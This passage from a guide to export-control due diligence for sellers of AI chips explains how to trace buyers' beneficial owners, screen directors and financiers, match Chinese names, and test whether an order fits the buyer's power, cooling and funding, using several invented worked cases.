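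The Singapore government gives a more favourable account. In *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State Mr Murali Pillai*, Pillai said that companies must verify the information periodically, that service providers also check it, and that ACRA validates it through risk-based audits. The two accounts can be reconciled. Companies must send their controllers a notice each year asking them to confirm their details, which catches a forgotten change of address, but a controller who lied the first time can confirm the same false details.

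### Malaysia, Hong Kong, mainland China and the offshore centres

In Malaysia and Hong Kong, a seller can buy the names of a private company's directors and shareholders from the public registry, but not the list of beneficial owners. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since December 2020, so under the main US licence test, an ultimate parent headquartered there is enough to trigger the licence requirement. Tracing the parent's own owners still matters for finding listed ones.

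Mainland China has a free public register, in Chinese, that shows the shareholders of ordinary limited companies and the capital each has promised to contribute. It is much less useful for joint-stock companies, because it shows their founding shareholders, not those who bought shares later. An analyst who can't read Chinese may also confuse companies whose English names are informal translations. The 18-character registration code identifies a company more reliably than any English name.

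In the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, shareholder lists are normally private. The usual substitute is a certificate of incumbency, in which the company's registered agent lists the directors and shareholders on a given date. The agent is a regulated firm that has to know its client, so its certificate carries more weight than the client's own statement. But the client pays the agent, and the agent relies largely on the client to report changes of ownership.

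### Legal Entity Identifiers and commercial databases

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company, and anyone can look it up for free. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation oversees the system, and approved issuers check each applicant against a business register. An LEI record can include two parents, using the accounting definition: the company that directly consolidates the holder in its accounts, and the one that does so at the top of the group.

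A company can have a controlling owner even if its LEI record shows no parent. The holder can give a reason for leaving the parent out, for example that its owners are natural persons, that nobody consolidates it in their accounts, or that the information isn't public. In the earlier example of Harbour Ltd, a listed Chinese firm held half of Bridge Ltd, which held half of Harbour. If no shareholder consolidated Harbour, its LEI record could truthfully show no parent. When a buyer declares its parent "non-public", the seller should ask the buyer about the parent, since BIS treats a refusal to disclose the parent's headquarters as a red flag.

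Few companies have a legal entity identifier (LEI). Regulators require the code mainly for trading securities and derivatives. By 2025, issuers had given out roughly three million worldwide, fewer than the number of companies on the UK register alone. A firm set up recently to buy servers may well lack one. A code usually costs less than $100 a year, so a seller can reasonably ask a large buyer to get one, and then read what the buyer reported to the issuer about its parent companies.

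Commercial databases combine registers from many countries, match names across alphabets and keep old copies of records that a registry has overwritten. The old copies are perhaps the most valuable for tracing ownership, because they can show who held a stake before a company was added to the Entity List. Vendors advertise records on hundreds of millions of companies, but a record may give a name and address and nothing about owners. Economists at the OECD found in 2020 that Orbis, one of the largest databases, covers bigger and older firms much better than small and young ones. New trading companies, which worry chip sellers most, are therefore the least likely to have a full record.

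Agreement between sources can also mislead. Suppose a company secretary files a false shareholding. The registry publishes it, the LEI issuer checks its own record against the registry, and two databases copy both. An analyst then finds four matching records that all come from one false filing. Checking who originally supplied each source's information helps show whether the sources are independent.

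### Documents from the buyer

Where registers are closed or thin, the seller needs the buyer's own papers. Each supports a different part of the chart:

| Document | What it can establish | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Share register | Who legally holds the shares on a given date | Get a copy from the company secretary or registered agent and compare it with the last public filing |
| Audited accounts | The parent and the ultimate controlling party | Find the auditor through its regulator and ask whether it signed these accounts |
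| Shareholders' agreement | Votes, vetoes and powers to appoint directors | Ask the other shareholders for their copy |
| Bank record of the payment for the shares | Who supplied the money | Ask the bank, with the buyer's written consent |
| Signed declaration | What the buyer says is true, and who is responsible for saying it | Compare it with everything else |

Audited accounts are an underused source for checking ownership. International accounting standards require a company to name its parent and, if different, its ultimate controlling party. The parent's own accounts often list its subsidiaries, so an analyst can check the shareholding in both companies' accounts. If the buyer claims an American parent but the parent's full list of subsidiaries omits the buyer, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

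A buyer can also arrange for the seller to see its entry in a register that is closed to the public. In Singapore, directors, company secretaries and corporate service providers can see a company's entry in the central register. The seller can make an order conditional on the service provider sending that entry directly. The seller can then check whether the buyer has told it and the government the same thing, though the entry may still be false.

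### Forgeries made with AI

Forging a convincing share certificate used to take skill. With generative AI, an unskilled person can make one in minutes, along with matching board minutes, letterheads and bank statements. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that criminals were using such tools to alter or create identity documents. Consistency between documents is now much weaker evidence that they are genuine than it was when a forger who invented 20 of them tended to make mistakes between them.

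Forgery-detection software helps only a little when forgeries are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 documents are forged, and the software catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. It will flag about 59 documents, so an analyst will have to clear about 50 false alarms to find the 9 forgeries, and will still miss one.

Checking the document with its issuer works better. A forger can change the auditor's signature on a PDF but not the auditor's own file, and a valid digital signature shows that no one has altered the document since the auditor signed it. The analyst has to find the auditor's contact details independently, because the telephone number on a forged letter will reach the forger. A video call isn't enough by itself. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a call in which the other participants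 were AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

Checking a genuine document with its issuer won't reveal that its contents are false. For example, if the buyer's directors signed a share register that leaves out an owner, the company secretary will confirm that the register is genuine.

### How records become stale

An ownership record that was accurate when filed can be out of date by the time the company buys computing power. In Hong Kong, for example, a private company lists its shareholders in an annual return, due within 42 days of the anniversary of its incorporation, and does not have to report share transfers in between. If the owner sells their shares the day after an anniversary, the public register can lawfully show the old owner for more than 13 months.

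Singapore's limits are much shorter, but they start only when the company learns of a change. The Singapore law firm Allen & Gledhill (2025) notes that in June 2025 the time for updating a company's private register of controllers rose from two business days to seven calendar days. The company then has two more business days to update the central register. If a controller never tells the company about a change, neither period begins. Missing filings add to the delay, and FATF found that about a quarter of Singapore's legal entities do not file their annual returns in a given year.

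The introduction of identity checks in the UK gives a rough idea of how much out-of-date information had built up. In the week before the checks became mandatory, Companies House accepted 62 percent more changes to records of controllers than in the same period of 2024. In the two weeks afterwards, the increase was 96 percent. Some of those filings probably recorded recent changes rather than correcting old information, but Companies House takes the surge as a sign that the checks prompted people to review and update their details.

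An analyst should note the dates when each shareholding last changed, when someone filed the change, and when the analyst looked it up, because a database record printed yesterday may show the shareholding as it stood two years ago.

### When two sources disagree

In this invented case, Lantern Ltd wants servers for a data centre in Japan. Its corporate chart and the UK register show different owners of its parent, Cove Ltd:

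```
Lantern's chart,                  UK register,
12 October 2026                   filing of 3 March 2026

Mr Lim (lives in Singapore)       Pine Ltd (Shanghai)    Mr Lim
   |                                     |                 |
   |  100%                               |  60%            |  40%
   v                                     +--------+--------+
Cove Ltd (UK)                                     v
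   |                                         Cove Ltd (UK)
   |  100%
   v
Lantern Ltd (Japan)
```

The sale depends on which is right. If Pine still owns 60 percent, Lantern has a parent in Shanghai and the seller needs a licence. If Mr Lim owns everything and Cove really has its headquarters in the UK, the headquarters test does not apply.

The analyst checks the dates first instead of assuming that the official record is correct. The two sources are seven months apart, so both could be true. A later entry in the UK register shows that Mr Lim's holding rose to "75 percent or more" on 20 May. The entry agrees with the chart, but Cove supplied the entry, so the same group has made the same statement twice.

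The analyst puts the order on hold and asks for evidence that Cove did not write: the signed transfer form, proof of payment, and Pine's accounts for the period of the sale. The form shows that Pine sold its shares for £100. Cove's last audited accounts put its net assets at £40 million, so a 60 percent stake would be worth about £24 million. The tax authority is unlikely to have a record of the sale, because UK stamp duty does not apply to share transfers of £1,000 or less.

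When the seller asks about the price, Mr Lim produces an agreement that lets Pine buy back the shares for £100 at any time. The seller should now treat Pine as the parent and apply for a licence, or ask BIS for its opinion before going further. The seller could reasonably have accepted the chart and kept the papers on file if Mr Lim had paid £24 million of his own money, Pine had kept no right to take back the shares, and Pine's audited accounts had shown a matching sale.

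### Nominees and accurate records

Every public record in the Lantern case was accurate. Mr Lim was a real person who could have passed an identity check, he legally held all the shares, and Cove reported the change. Company registers record legal ownership. The agreement that gives someone else the benefit of the shares is a private contract, which the parties can keep secret. A beneficial-ownership register is supposed to record that agreement, but it depends on one of the parties reporting it.

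Nominees are also common in ordinary business. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign founders often hire a local one. Since June 2025 ACRA has kept central registers of nominee directors and nominee shareholders, and existing companies had until the end of that year to report theirs. But ACRA's guidance leaves it to nominee shareholders to tell the company that they are nominees and who nominated them. Most with nothing to hide will probably do so, but a nominee hired to conceal a Chinese parent has a strong reason not to.

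Some nominees don't know they are nominees. FATF describes a Singapore case in which staff of a corporate service provider used one person's identity, without that person's consent, to make them a director of more than 200 companies, most owned by foreigners. ACRA cancelled the provider's registration in 2021. An identity check or a telephone call to the supposed director would have exposed the arrangement, but neither would expose a willing nominee who confirms everything.

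To find a willing nominee, an analyst has to look at evidence of money and control, such as who paid for the shares, who receives the dividends, who can replace the directors, and whether anyone else holds an option or a power of attorney over the shares. The nominee's own circumstances can also be evidence. If a 26-year-old office clerk appears to own a company with £40 million in assets, the seller should ask where the money came from. A clerk with a plausible story, a genuine loan agreement and a bank account that paid for the shares may still pass the check, because the seller has no power to demand the lender's bank records.

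## Screening directors, counterparties and financiers

Searching only the buyer's name can miss a restricted company that controls the buyer through a nominee. Network screening also checks whether the people and firms connected to the buyer are restricted or tied to restricted parties. The analyst starts from the ownership chart and adds directors, addresses, phone numbers, lenders and the bank accounts used to pay the invoices. The result is a graph in which each person, company, address or account is a point and each relationship is a line between two points.

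In this invented example, two Malaysian residents own all the shares of the buyer, Quay Ltd:

```
Summit Ltd (China, on the Entity List)
   |
   |  has the same finance director as
   |
Delta Leasing Ltd (Hong Kong)
   |
   |  lends most of the purchase price to
   |
Quay Ltd (Malaysia, the buyer)
   |
   |  has the same registered address as
   |
3,000 other companies, one of them on the Entity List
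```

Quay's link to Summit matters far more than its link to the listed company at the same address, although Summit is two steps away and the listed company only one. Delta's loan may give Delta power over Quay, and Summit's finance director may decide what Delta does. The shared address probably shows only that Quay and 3,000 other companies hired the same registration agent.

### How far to follow a connection

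If every person or firm on the graph has ten further connections, following them for three steps leads to about 1,100 others (10 + 100 + 1,000). No analyst can look into that many for each buyer, so a provider needs a rule for when to stop. One workable rule is to give each kind of link a weight, multiply the weights along a path, and stop when the product falls below 0.25. The weights below are illustrative and not set by law.

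| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| Owns most of the shares, or can appoint most of the board | 1 |
| Supplies most of the money, or pays the invoices | 0.8 |
| Has the same chief executive, finance director or other full-time manager | 0.7 |
| Owns a minority stake of 10 percent or more, or uses the same private phone number or email domain | 0.5 |
| Trades regularly with the buyer | 0.3 |
| Has the same address or outside director as many unrelated firms | 0.5 divided by the number of those firms |

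Quay's path to Summit scores 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, so the analyst follows it. The path to the listed neighbour scores 0.5 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.0002. Under this rule an analyst follows majority ownership to the top of any chain, shared managers for three steps, minority stakes for two steps and trading partners for one step.

The scores only help an analyst decide what to look at first. They are not probabilities, and the analyst should not add them together without checking where each link came from. A registration agent often supplies a company's address, phone number and local director in one package, so a single relationship appears as three links on the graph.

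### Which lists to search

The seller then searches restricted-party lists for each name on the graph. American sellers usually start with the International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* (CSL), a free database, updated daily, that combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. AI Analytics' *US Consolidated Screening List (trade.gov CSL)* gives an undated count of 25,660 parties and 31,341 aliases.

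The consequences of a match depend on the list:

| List | What a true match means |
|---|---|
| Entity List | The seller may need a licence that it would not need for another buyer |
| Denied Persons List | BIS has taken away the party's export privileges, and any dealing that breaches the order is illegal |
| Unverified List | BIS could not verify the party in an earlier transaction, which is a red flag for the seller to resolve |
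| Military End User List | The seller needs a licence for specified goods |
| Specially Designated Nationals List | Americans generally may not deal with the party, and BIS also requires a licence for some categories |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Americans may not trade the party's securities, but the listing alone does not forbid selling goods to it |

The International Trade Administration tells users to check the official publication before acting on a match, because the combined list is only an aid. The combined list also leaves out lists that a chip seller may want, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and those of other governments. Commercial services cover more lists. The standard package in a July 2026 catalogue from the software company Descartes (2026) has more than 50 from the United States, the United Nations and the European Union.

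A buyer may be restricted even if a search finds no matches. The headquarters test covers any company whose ultimate parent is in China, and most Chinese companies are not on any list. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, the CSL will also leave out many firms subject to Entity List restrictions because of their owners.

### How the software compares names

An exact-spelling search would miss a listed person whose name is one letter off on the invoice. Most tools therefore use "fuzzy" matching, which scores how alike two names are. The CSL's version counts the changes needed to turn one word into another, according to the International Trade Administration's explanation when it introduced the feature. "Star" is one change away from "stir", "stars" and "tar".

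The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, combines several methods. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* describes two of them. Soundex keeps a name's first letter and turns the later consonants into numbers, so that names that sound alike in English get the same code. Jaro-Winkler compares the letters themselves:

```
Jaro score = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

m = letters the names share in nearly the same position
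a, b = the lengths of the two names
t = half the number of shared letters that are in a different order

Jaro-Winkler score = Jaro score + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro score)

p = identical letters at the start of both names, up to four
```

"Chen" and "Chan" each have four letters and share three, which gives a score of (0.75 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.83. The shared "Ch" at the start raises the score to 0.87, or 87 out of 100.

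Users then choose a minimum score. Most Thomson Reuters customers set it at 80 percent, according to the company's *DPS Search Engine*. OFAC (2014) does not recommend a figure, leaving users to choose one based on their assessment of risk. A low minimum quickly produces too many alerts to manage. If 10,000 buyers have ten connected names each, comparing those names with the 57,000 names and aliases on the CSL takes 5.7 billion comparisons. Even one false match per million would produce 5,700 alerts.

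A provider should record the tool and the minimum score it used, because the same search can give different results later. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) says the office added a new algorithm in January 2021, and advises users who had tested the old version to test again. Searches by address or identity number can miss near matches because, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), the fuzzy matching applies only to the name field.

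### Why Chinese names cause misses and false matches

Fuzzy matching works well for typing errors, but a Chinese name can have several correct spellings. Mandarin, Cantonese and Hokkien speakers pronounce the same written surname differently, and families in Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia often spell it as they pronounce it. These scores come from the formula above, and OFAC's tool may give different ones because it also uses other methods.

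| Two spellings | Are they the same surname? | Jaro-Winkler score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zheng | No, usually 张 and 郑 | 89 |
| Chen and Chan | Yes, 陈 in Mandarin and Cantonese | 87 |
| Zhang and Cheung | Yes, 张 in Mandarin and Cantonese | 70 |
| Chen and Tan | Yes, 陈 in Mandarin and Hokkien | 53 |

With a minimum match score of 80, a search for Zhang returns people called Zheng but misses the same surname spelled Cheung. Lowering the minimum to 50 would let a search for Chen find Tan, but it would also return a great many unrelated names. Soundex doesn't help much, because it always keeps the first letter, so it gives Zhang and Cheung different codes.

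Matching names in Chinese characters solves part of the problem, so the questionnaire should ask for names in their original script. For this to work, the list has to include the characters, and the software has to treat their simplified and traditional forms as the same. An analyst also needs a date of birth or an identity number to distinguish people who share a name, such as the nearly 300,000 people in China called 张伟 (Zhang Wei).

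Chinese company names have similar problems. Many combine a place, a trade name, an industry and a legal form, as in "Shenzhen [trade name] Technology Co., Ltd". Thousands of unrelated firms share everything except the trade name, so comparing whole names makes them look alike. A firm might also translate its trade name on one document and spell it phonetically on another. "North Star" and "Beixing" can be the same company, but comparing the letters won't show it. Screeners can match the two names by the company's 18-character Chinese registration code if the list or a register gives it.

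Some tools use this additional information to adjust their scores. OpenSanctions, which publishes sanctions data, has a matching method modelled on OFAC's. The method can lower a score when the country, date of birth or company number differs (*Tuning the matching algorithm*). The vendor ComplyAdvantage gives more weight to a match on a rare name than on a common one, according to its *How the Search Algorithm Works*.

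Companies also change their names, so the analyst should search every former name in the company register and note any change that came soon after a blacklisting. One of the two Californian chip buyers that CBS News reported to be Chinese-owned changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent, according to a summary of the investigation in ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026).

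### Shared directors and addresses

A director who also works for a listed company, such as Summit, can be a sign of control that the share register doesn't show. Directors owe legal duties to each company they serve, but one who draws a full-time salary from Summit has a reason to do what Summit wants. If three of a buyer's five directors are Summit employees, they can outvote the other two. Even one Summit employee on the board may tell Summit what the buyer has in stock and who rents it.

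Most shared directors are much weaker evidence of common ownership. A local director whom foreign founders hire in Singapore, for example, may serve many unrelated clients. A person on 200 boards connects 19,900 pairs of companies, and an analyst who treated each pair as a possible case of common ownership would get almost entirely false leads.

Counting directorships isn't enough to tell a nominee director from a working one, since the finance director of a large group may sit on the boards of 30 subsidiaries. The analyst should instead count the unrelated corporate groups a director serves, then check who pays the director's salary and whether the director signs contracts or attends meetings. Appointment dates are useful too. If the same three people joined the boards of a buyer and a lender in the same week, and have no other directorships, the two companies probably have a common organiser.

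Addresses need screening too. If two companies share a warehouse, that is worth asking about, but a shared registration agent's office usually is not, because thousands of companies may use the same one. BIS has also put some addresses on the Entity List, and a sale to a buyer at one of them may need a licence even if the buyer's name is not listed.

However, if an unlisted parent is registered at a listed address, its subsidiaries elsewhere do not come under the ownership rule for that reason alone. In the Federal Register notice that introduced the Affiliates Rule (2025), BIS explained that corporate secretarial or logistics companies associated with a lot of diversion may operate at listed addresses, but that subsidiaries elsewhere may not present the same risk. This is a good argument for applying an address match only to companies at that address.

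### What BIS says about minority stakes and boards

In the same Federal Register notice, BIS warns that significant minority stakes held by a listed party are a red flag, as are "other significant ties" to one, such as overlapping board membership. The law firm MassPoint (2025) reads this as a duty to inquire wherever the facts suggest that a listed party controls, or may control, the buyer.

BIS also added a new warning sign, Red Flag 29, to the regulations. It applies when a seller knows that a listed party owns some of the buyer but can't find out how much. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* describes an "affirmative duty" to determine the percentage. If the seller can't, it needs a licence unless an exception applies. The application has to name the listed owners, describe the seller's research and explain why it failed, so the analyst should record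 unsuccessful searches too.

Red Flag 29 is not in force as of December 2026, because the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it along with the rest of the Affiliates Rule. Sellers still have good reason to look for the same ties, because the general duty to inquire about suspicious circumstances predates the Affiliates Rule and the remote access rule separately requires due diligence.

BIS has not said how many shared directors count as an overlap. A retired professor who sits on the boards of both the buyer and a listed manufacturer is a weak tie. The tie is strong if three of the buyer's five directors are current managers at the manufacturer. In that case, the seller should ask who appointed them and whether they can be outvoted.

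### Financiers who control without owning

AI servers are expensive, and whoever pays for them usually wants something in return. Suppose Quay plans to install 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million, at a cost of $50 million. The money comes from three places:

- The two Malaysian shareholders put in $2 million and own all the shares.
- Delta Leasing lends $33 million. It can veto new customers, and can take the servers and the shares if Quay misses a payment.
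- A technology company in Shanghai pays $15 million in advance for exclusive use of 95 percent of the chips for five years.

Delta and the Shanghai company have a stake of zero under every test based on shareholdings. But Delta can decide whom Quay serves, and the Shanghai company will use about 15 million TPP, above the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million. The supplier therefore needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement. The older headquarters test might also apply, since the Shanghai company's money helped pay for the chips.

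The loan could later change the buyer's legal position. If Quay missed a payment and Delta took the shares, Quay would have a parent in Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China. The provider's contract should require Quay to report a default or a transfer of shares, because the register might not show it for months.

| Funding | How the financier can gain control | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
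| Equity | Rights to appoint directors, or loans that convert into shares | Share terms and the investment agreement |
| Debt | Vetoes over customers or budgets, and a claim on shares or servers after a default | Parts of the loan agreement that deal with vetoes, security and default |
| Lease | The leasing company owns the chips and may take them back | The lease, and any limits on moving the chips |
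| Guarantee | The guarantor may demand a say, or a claim on the company, in return | The guarantee and the reason for giving it |
| Prepayment | Exclusive use, a choice of equipment, or the right to run the site | The tenant's contract and proof of payment |

None of these arrangements is suspicious in itself. Companies often borrow against AI chips, and a legitimate data-centre business can get most of its revenue from one tenant. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of the American cloud firm CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 but was not its parent company. Large Chinese banks also lend to many ordinary businesses in Southeast Asia.

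A loan's terms are more informative than the lender's nationality. A bank loan at a market rate with a normal repayment schedule needs few questions. A loan is more worrying when the lender has no other borrowers, there is no repayment date, or a guarantor has no visible connection to the buyer. The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, involve both directors and funding.

### What a provider may ask to see

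A private seller can generally make seeing the buyer's loan agreement a condition of the sale, though it can't force the buyer to hand it over. If the buyer has promised its lender confidentiality, it needs the lender's consent to share the agreement. A copy with the interest rate and fees blacked out is usually enough, since the analyst needs the parties, amount, purpose, vetoes and consequences of default. The provider can also see, without asking, the name on the account that pays its invoices.

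Information about people raises more legal problems than information about companies. EU data protection law lets a firm process personal data to comply with a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or national law, so an American export rule doesn't qualify. The provider will usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, and show that it collects no more than it needs and that the person's interests do not outweigh its own. On that basis, it can easily defend asking for directors' birth dates, but would struggle to justify asking for their relatives' bank statements.

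Research inside China is risky for the people who do it. Laws from 2021 forbid companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five local employees. A seller should get Chinese legal advice before commissioning local inquiries, and may have to settle for documents that the buyer can lawfully send.

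### The arithmetic of rare fronts

Fronts are probably rare among buyers, so even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Nobody knows the real number of fronts, but take an invented example in which a provider has 10,000 buyers, of whom 20 are fronts. Its network check catches 90 percent of fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine buyers, so it flags 18 fronts and 499 genuine buyers. A separate check of funding catches 80 percent of fronts, or 16, and wrongly flags genuine buyers at the same rate.

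| | Fronts | Genuine buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Buyers that fail the network check | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Buyers that fail both checks | About 14 | About 25 | About 39 |

After the network check, only 18 of the 517 flagged buyers, or 3.5 percent, are fronts. The funding check raises that share to about 37 percent, so the analyst can investigate every buyer still flagged. However, about six of the 20 fronts have by then passed at least one check and are no longer flagged.

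Real screening can be worse than the network check in this example. SentiLink's *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common* estimates that 98 to 99 percent of the sanctions alerts it sampled from older systems were false. SentiLink sells a competing product and sampled only American consumers, so the figure may not hold for companies buying servers.

A provider could instead investigate every buyer that fails at least one check. That would catch about 19.6 of the 20 fronts on average, but would also flag 973 genuine buyers. Screening a riskier group more closely may work better. If 15 of the 20 fronts are among 500 resellers, running only the network check on those resellers would flag about 38 of them, including 13 or 14 fronts. That is nearly as precise as running both checks on every buyer, but it would miss the five fronts outside the group.

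The calculation for two checks assumes that they are independent, meaning that a genuine buyer that fails one is no more likely to fail the other. This is often untrue. Suppose the same registration agent triggers both checks because it supplies the buyer's director and receives post for the buyer's lender. If half of the 499 genuine buyers flagged by the network check also fail the funding check, both checks flag about 250 genuine buyers instead of 25. Adding the 14 fronts gives about 264 flagged buyers, of which only 5 percent are fronts.

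Dependence between the checks also affects how many fronts get through. The same adviser may supply a well-prepared front with both a clean nominee director and a clean lender. If the two fronts that pass the network check also pass the funding check, investigating every buyer that fails either check still misses both fronts. If the checks were independent, it would miss fewer than one on average.

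A provider can use its own records to test whether the network and funding checks duplicate each other. Among buyers it has investigated and found genuine, the funding check should flag about the same proportion of those that failed the network check as of those that passed it. If it flags 50 percent of those that failed and 3 percent of those that passed, the two checks are measuring much the same thing. Bank payment records, or a letter sent directly by a lender, would add more information than another database built from the same registers.

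### Guilt by association

Critics can fairly say that network screening treats people as suspects because of whom they know. A director may be flagged because they once worked with someone who later joined a listed firm, or because they share a common name with a stranger. The burden will fall mostly on people with Chinese names or careers in China, and a small company may lose an order while it proves its innocence.

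The usual reply is that a link is only a reason to ask more questions. BIS's rules support this. A buyer's presence on the Unverified List is a red flag for the seller to resolve. A minority stake held by a party on the Entity List calls for more inquiry but doesn't by itself subject the company to that list's restrictions. BIS also declined to extend the Affiliates Rule to subsidiaries of companies on the Unverified List, because those subsidiaries may not meet the list's criteria. BIS can extend a denial order to people and firms connected to the denied party through ownership, control, a position of responsibility or other business ties, but it first gives them notice and a chance to respond.

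A private seller doesn't have to offer that procedure, and a reply is useful only if the seller is willing to ask for it and read it. Refusing an order is often cheaper than investigating it. If the provider in the example turned away everyone who failed the network check, it would lose about 28 genuine customers for each front it stopped. Banks have done this under money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms rather than paying to assess each one.

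Links that a buyer can explain or change are also more useful to ask about than where someone was born or studied. If a listed company's employee sits on the buyer's board, for example, the buyer can produce the appointment letter, show who holds the other votes or replace the director. According to *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips*, CBS found that the chief executive of one of the Californian buyers had graduated from a Chinese military university. The degree might justify asking about current military work, but the company's Chinese owner is much stronger evidence. Several Chinese universities with defence ties are on the Entity List, but their listings do not extend to their graduates.

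Treating nationality or ancestry as a sign of risk can be illegal. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality and ethnic origin as part of race and covers businesses that serve the public. A US civil rights law from 1866 bars racial discrimination in private contracts, and the Supreme Court has interpreted this to include discrimination by ancestry. A provider can ask where a company has its headquarters because the export rules depend on it. A director's surname or place of birth can help distinguish them from someone with a similar name, but it is not a reason to refuse a sale.

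## Comparing purchases with the stated business

A buyer whose ownership raises no concerns and who has no ties to restricted parties can still order more chips than its business could use. To catch this, an analyst estimates what the chips would cost and what running them would require, then considers whether a company with the buyer's age, staff, money, site and customers could buy and run them. If it couldn't, the chips may be going to someone else.

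This plausibility check is useful because some of the requirements are physical, and so harder to fake than a share register, which a cooperative company secretary can falsify. For example, a half-megawatt electricity connection cannot power a megawatt of servers.

### An order for 1,024 accelerators

Heron Ltd, a hypothetical company in Johor, Malaysia, orders 1,024 Nvidia H200 AI chips. It is 14 months old, has 12 employees, and says it will rent the chips to Southeast Asian firms that want to run AI models. The seller needs a licence regardless of Heron's plans, because Heron is in Malaysia and has no American parent. The seller must still find out whether Heron's account is true before repeating it to BIS.

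H200s usually come in servers of eight, so Heron needs 128 servers. At an assumed $320,000 each, they cost about $41 million. Networking, storage and installation add another 25 percent, bringing the total to about $51 million. A real seller would use its own quote.

Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for its own eight-chip H200 server. The other two figures in this calculation are assumptions that vary from site to site:

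```
128 servers × 10.2 kW            = 1,306 kW
+ 10% for network and storage    = 1,436 kW
× 1.4 for cooling and losses     = 2,011 kW, or about 2 megawatts
```

Nearly all the electricity that reaches the computers turns into heat, so the cooling system has to remove about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 410 household air conditioners can. With four servers to a rack, Heron needs 32 server racks, plus perhaps eight racks for networking and storage. At 3 square metres per rack, including the aisles, they would take up 120 square metres. Each server rack would draw about 41 kW, which many older buildings cannot supply. In a building limited to 12 kW per rack, each rack could hold only one server, so Heron would need about 410 square metres.

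The analyst also estimates how much business Heron needs. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs about $10.2 million a year before interest. Electricity at 11 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $1.5 million, and staff and rent add perhaps $2 million. At $3 per chip-hour, Heron has to keep about 520 chips rented around the clock to cover its costs.

| | What the order needs | What Heron can show | Result |
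|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $51 million | $6 million in cash and a signed bank loan of $20 million | $25 million short |
| Electricity | 2 megawatts | A contract for 600 kW | Enough for 38 of the 128 servers |
| Cooling | 1.4 megawatts of heat removed | Chillers rated at 450 kW | Enough for 40 servers |
| Floor space | 120 square metres | A lease on 200 square metres | Enough, if the racks get 41 kW each |
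| Customers | About 520 chips rented continuously | Letters from firms that want 100 | About a fifth of what it needs |

The site can run 38 servers, or 304 chips, so it cannot run the other 720 chips. There may be a good explanation. The electricity company may be connecting the site in stages, Heron may have a second site, or a lender may be waiting for a confirmed order. Each of these should have produced a document, such as a connection schedule, a second lease or a lender's written offer. The funding checks in the previous section cover the source of the missing $25 million.

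The seller could also offer to deliver 38 servers now and the other 90 when there is power to run them. If Heron is honest, it would lose very little by waiting. If it insists on taking all 128 at once, the seller should ask why it wants to leave $29 million of servers in a warehouse, where they lose value and earn nothing.

The estimates are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if cooling and losses added only 20 percent to the servers' power use, Heron's site could run 44 servers instead of 38. A shortfall of 10 percent would mean nothing, because the assumptions could easily be wrong by that much.

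Floor space is the weakest of these tests, and newer equipment makes it weaker. The same number of Nvidia B300s would fit in 15 racks of 72 chips, which almost any warehouse could hold. But they would draw about 2 megawatts, not counting cooling, so the buyer needs to show a large electricity contract and a liquid cooling system.

### Red flags in the buyer's profile, address and site

BIS has long told exporters to be suspicious when a product doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, such as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) added eleven red flags for AI chips. The table lists those that help judge whether a purchase is plausible, with a possible innocent explanation for each.

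| Subject | Red flag | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Business profile | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | It is a new company or has only recently needed them |
| | It received some before then, and far more afterwards | Its AI business grew |
| | It has little or no online presence, or its English and other websites differ in worrying ways | It is working in secret, or translated its website badly |
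| | The named recipient is a freight forwarder, bank, mail centre or similar firm with no obvious use for many chips | It is receiving the goods for a buyer that the seller has checked |
| Delivery address | The customer gives only a home address, for more chips than one person would use | The founder works from home and hasn't yet named the data centre |
| | Nobody can say where the chips will finally go | The buyer is still choosing a site |
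| | The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | It gave its registered office by mistake |
| | The address matches or resembles that of a listed party | Both use the same registration agent |
| Data-centre capacity | The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | It is still under construction |

The first two red flags are weak on their own because demand for AI chips rose sharply everywhere after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the US controls began. Almost every AI company founded since then will trigger the first one. The guidance also recommends checking whether the customer was incorporated after October 2022, but for a new company this largely repeats the same fact, so an analyst shouldn't count it twice.

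If a buyer lacks the power to run the servers it has ordered, that is a much stronger red flag a week before delivery than a year before, when the buyer could reasonably not have the power yet.

BIS recommends getting written confirmation from the data centre that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the type of server ordered. Heron's landlord could truthfully confirm both points even if it supplied power for only 38 servers. The seller should therefore ask the landlord to state in writing how many kilowatts and racks the buyer has contracted for, and from what date.

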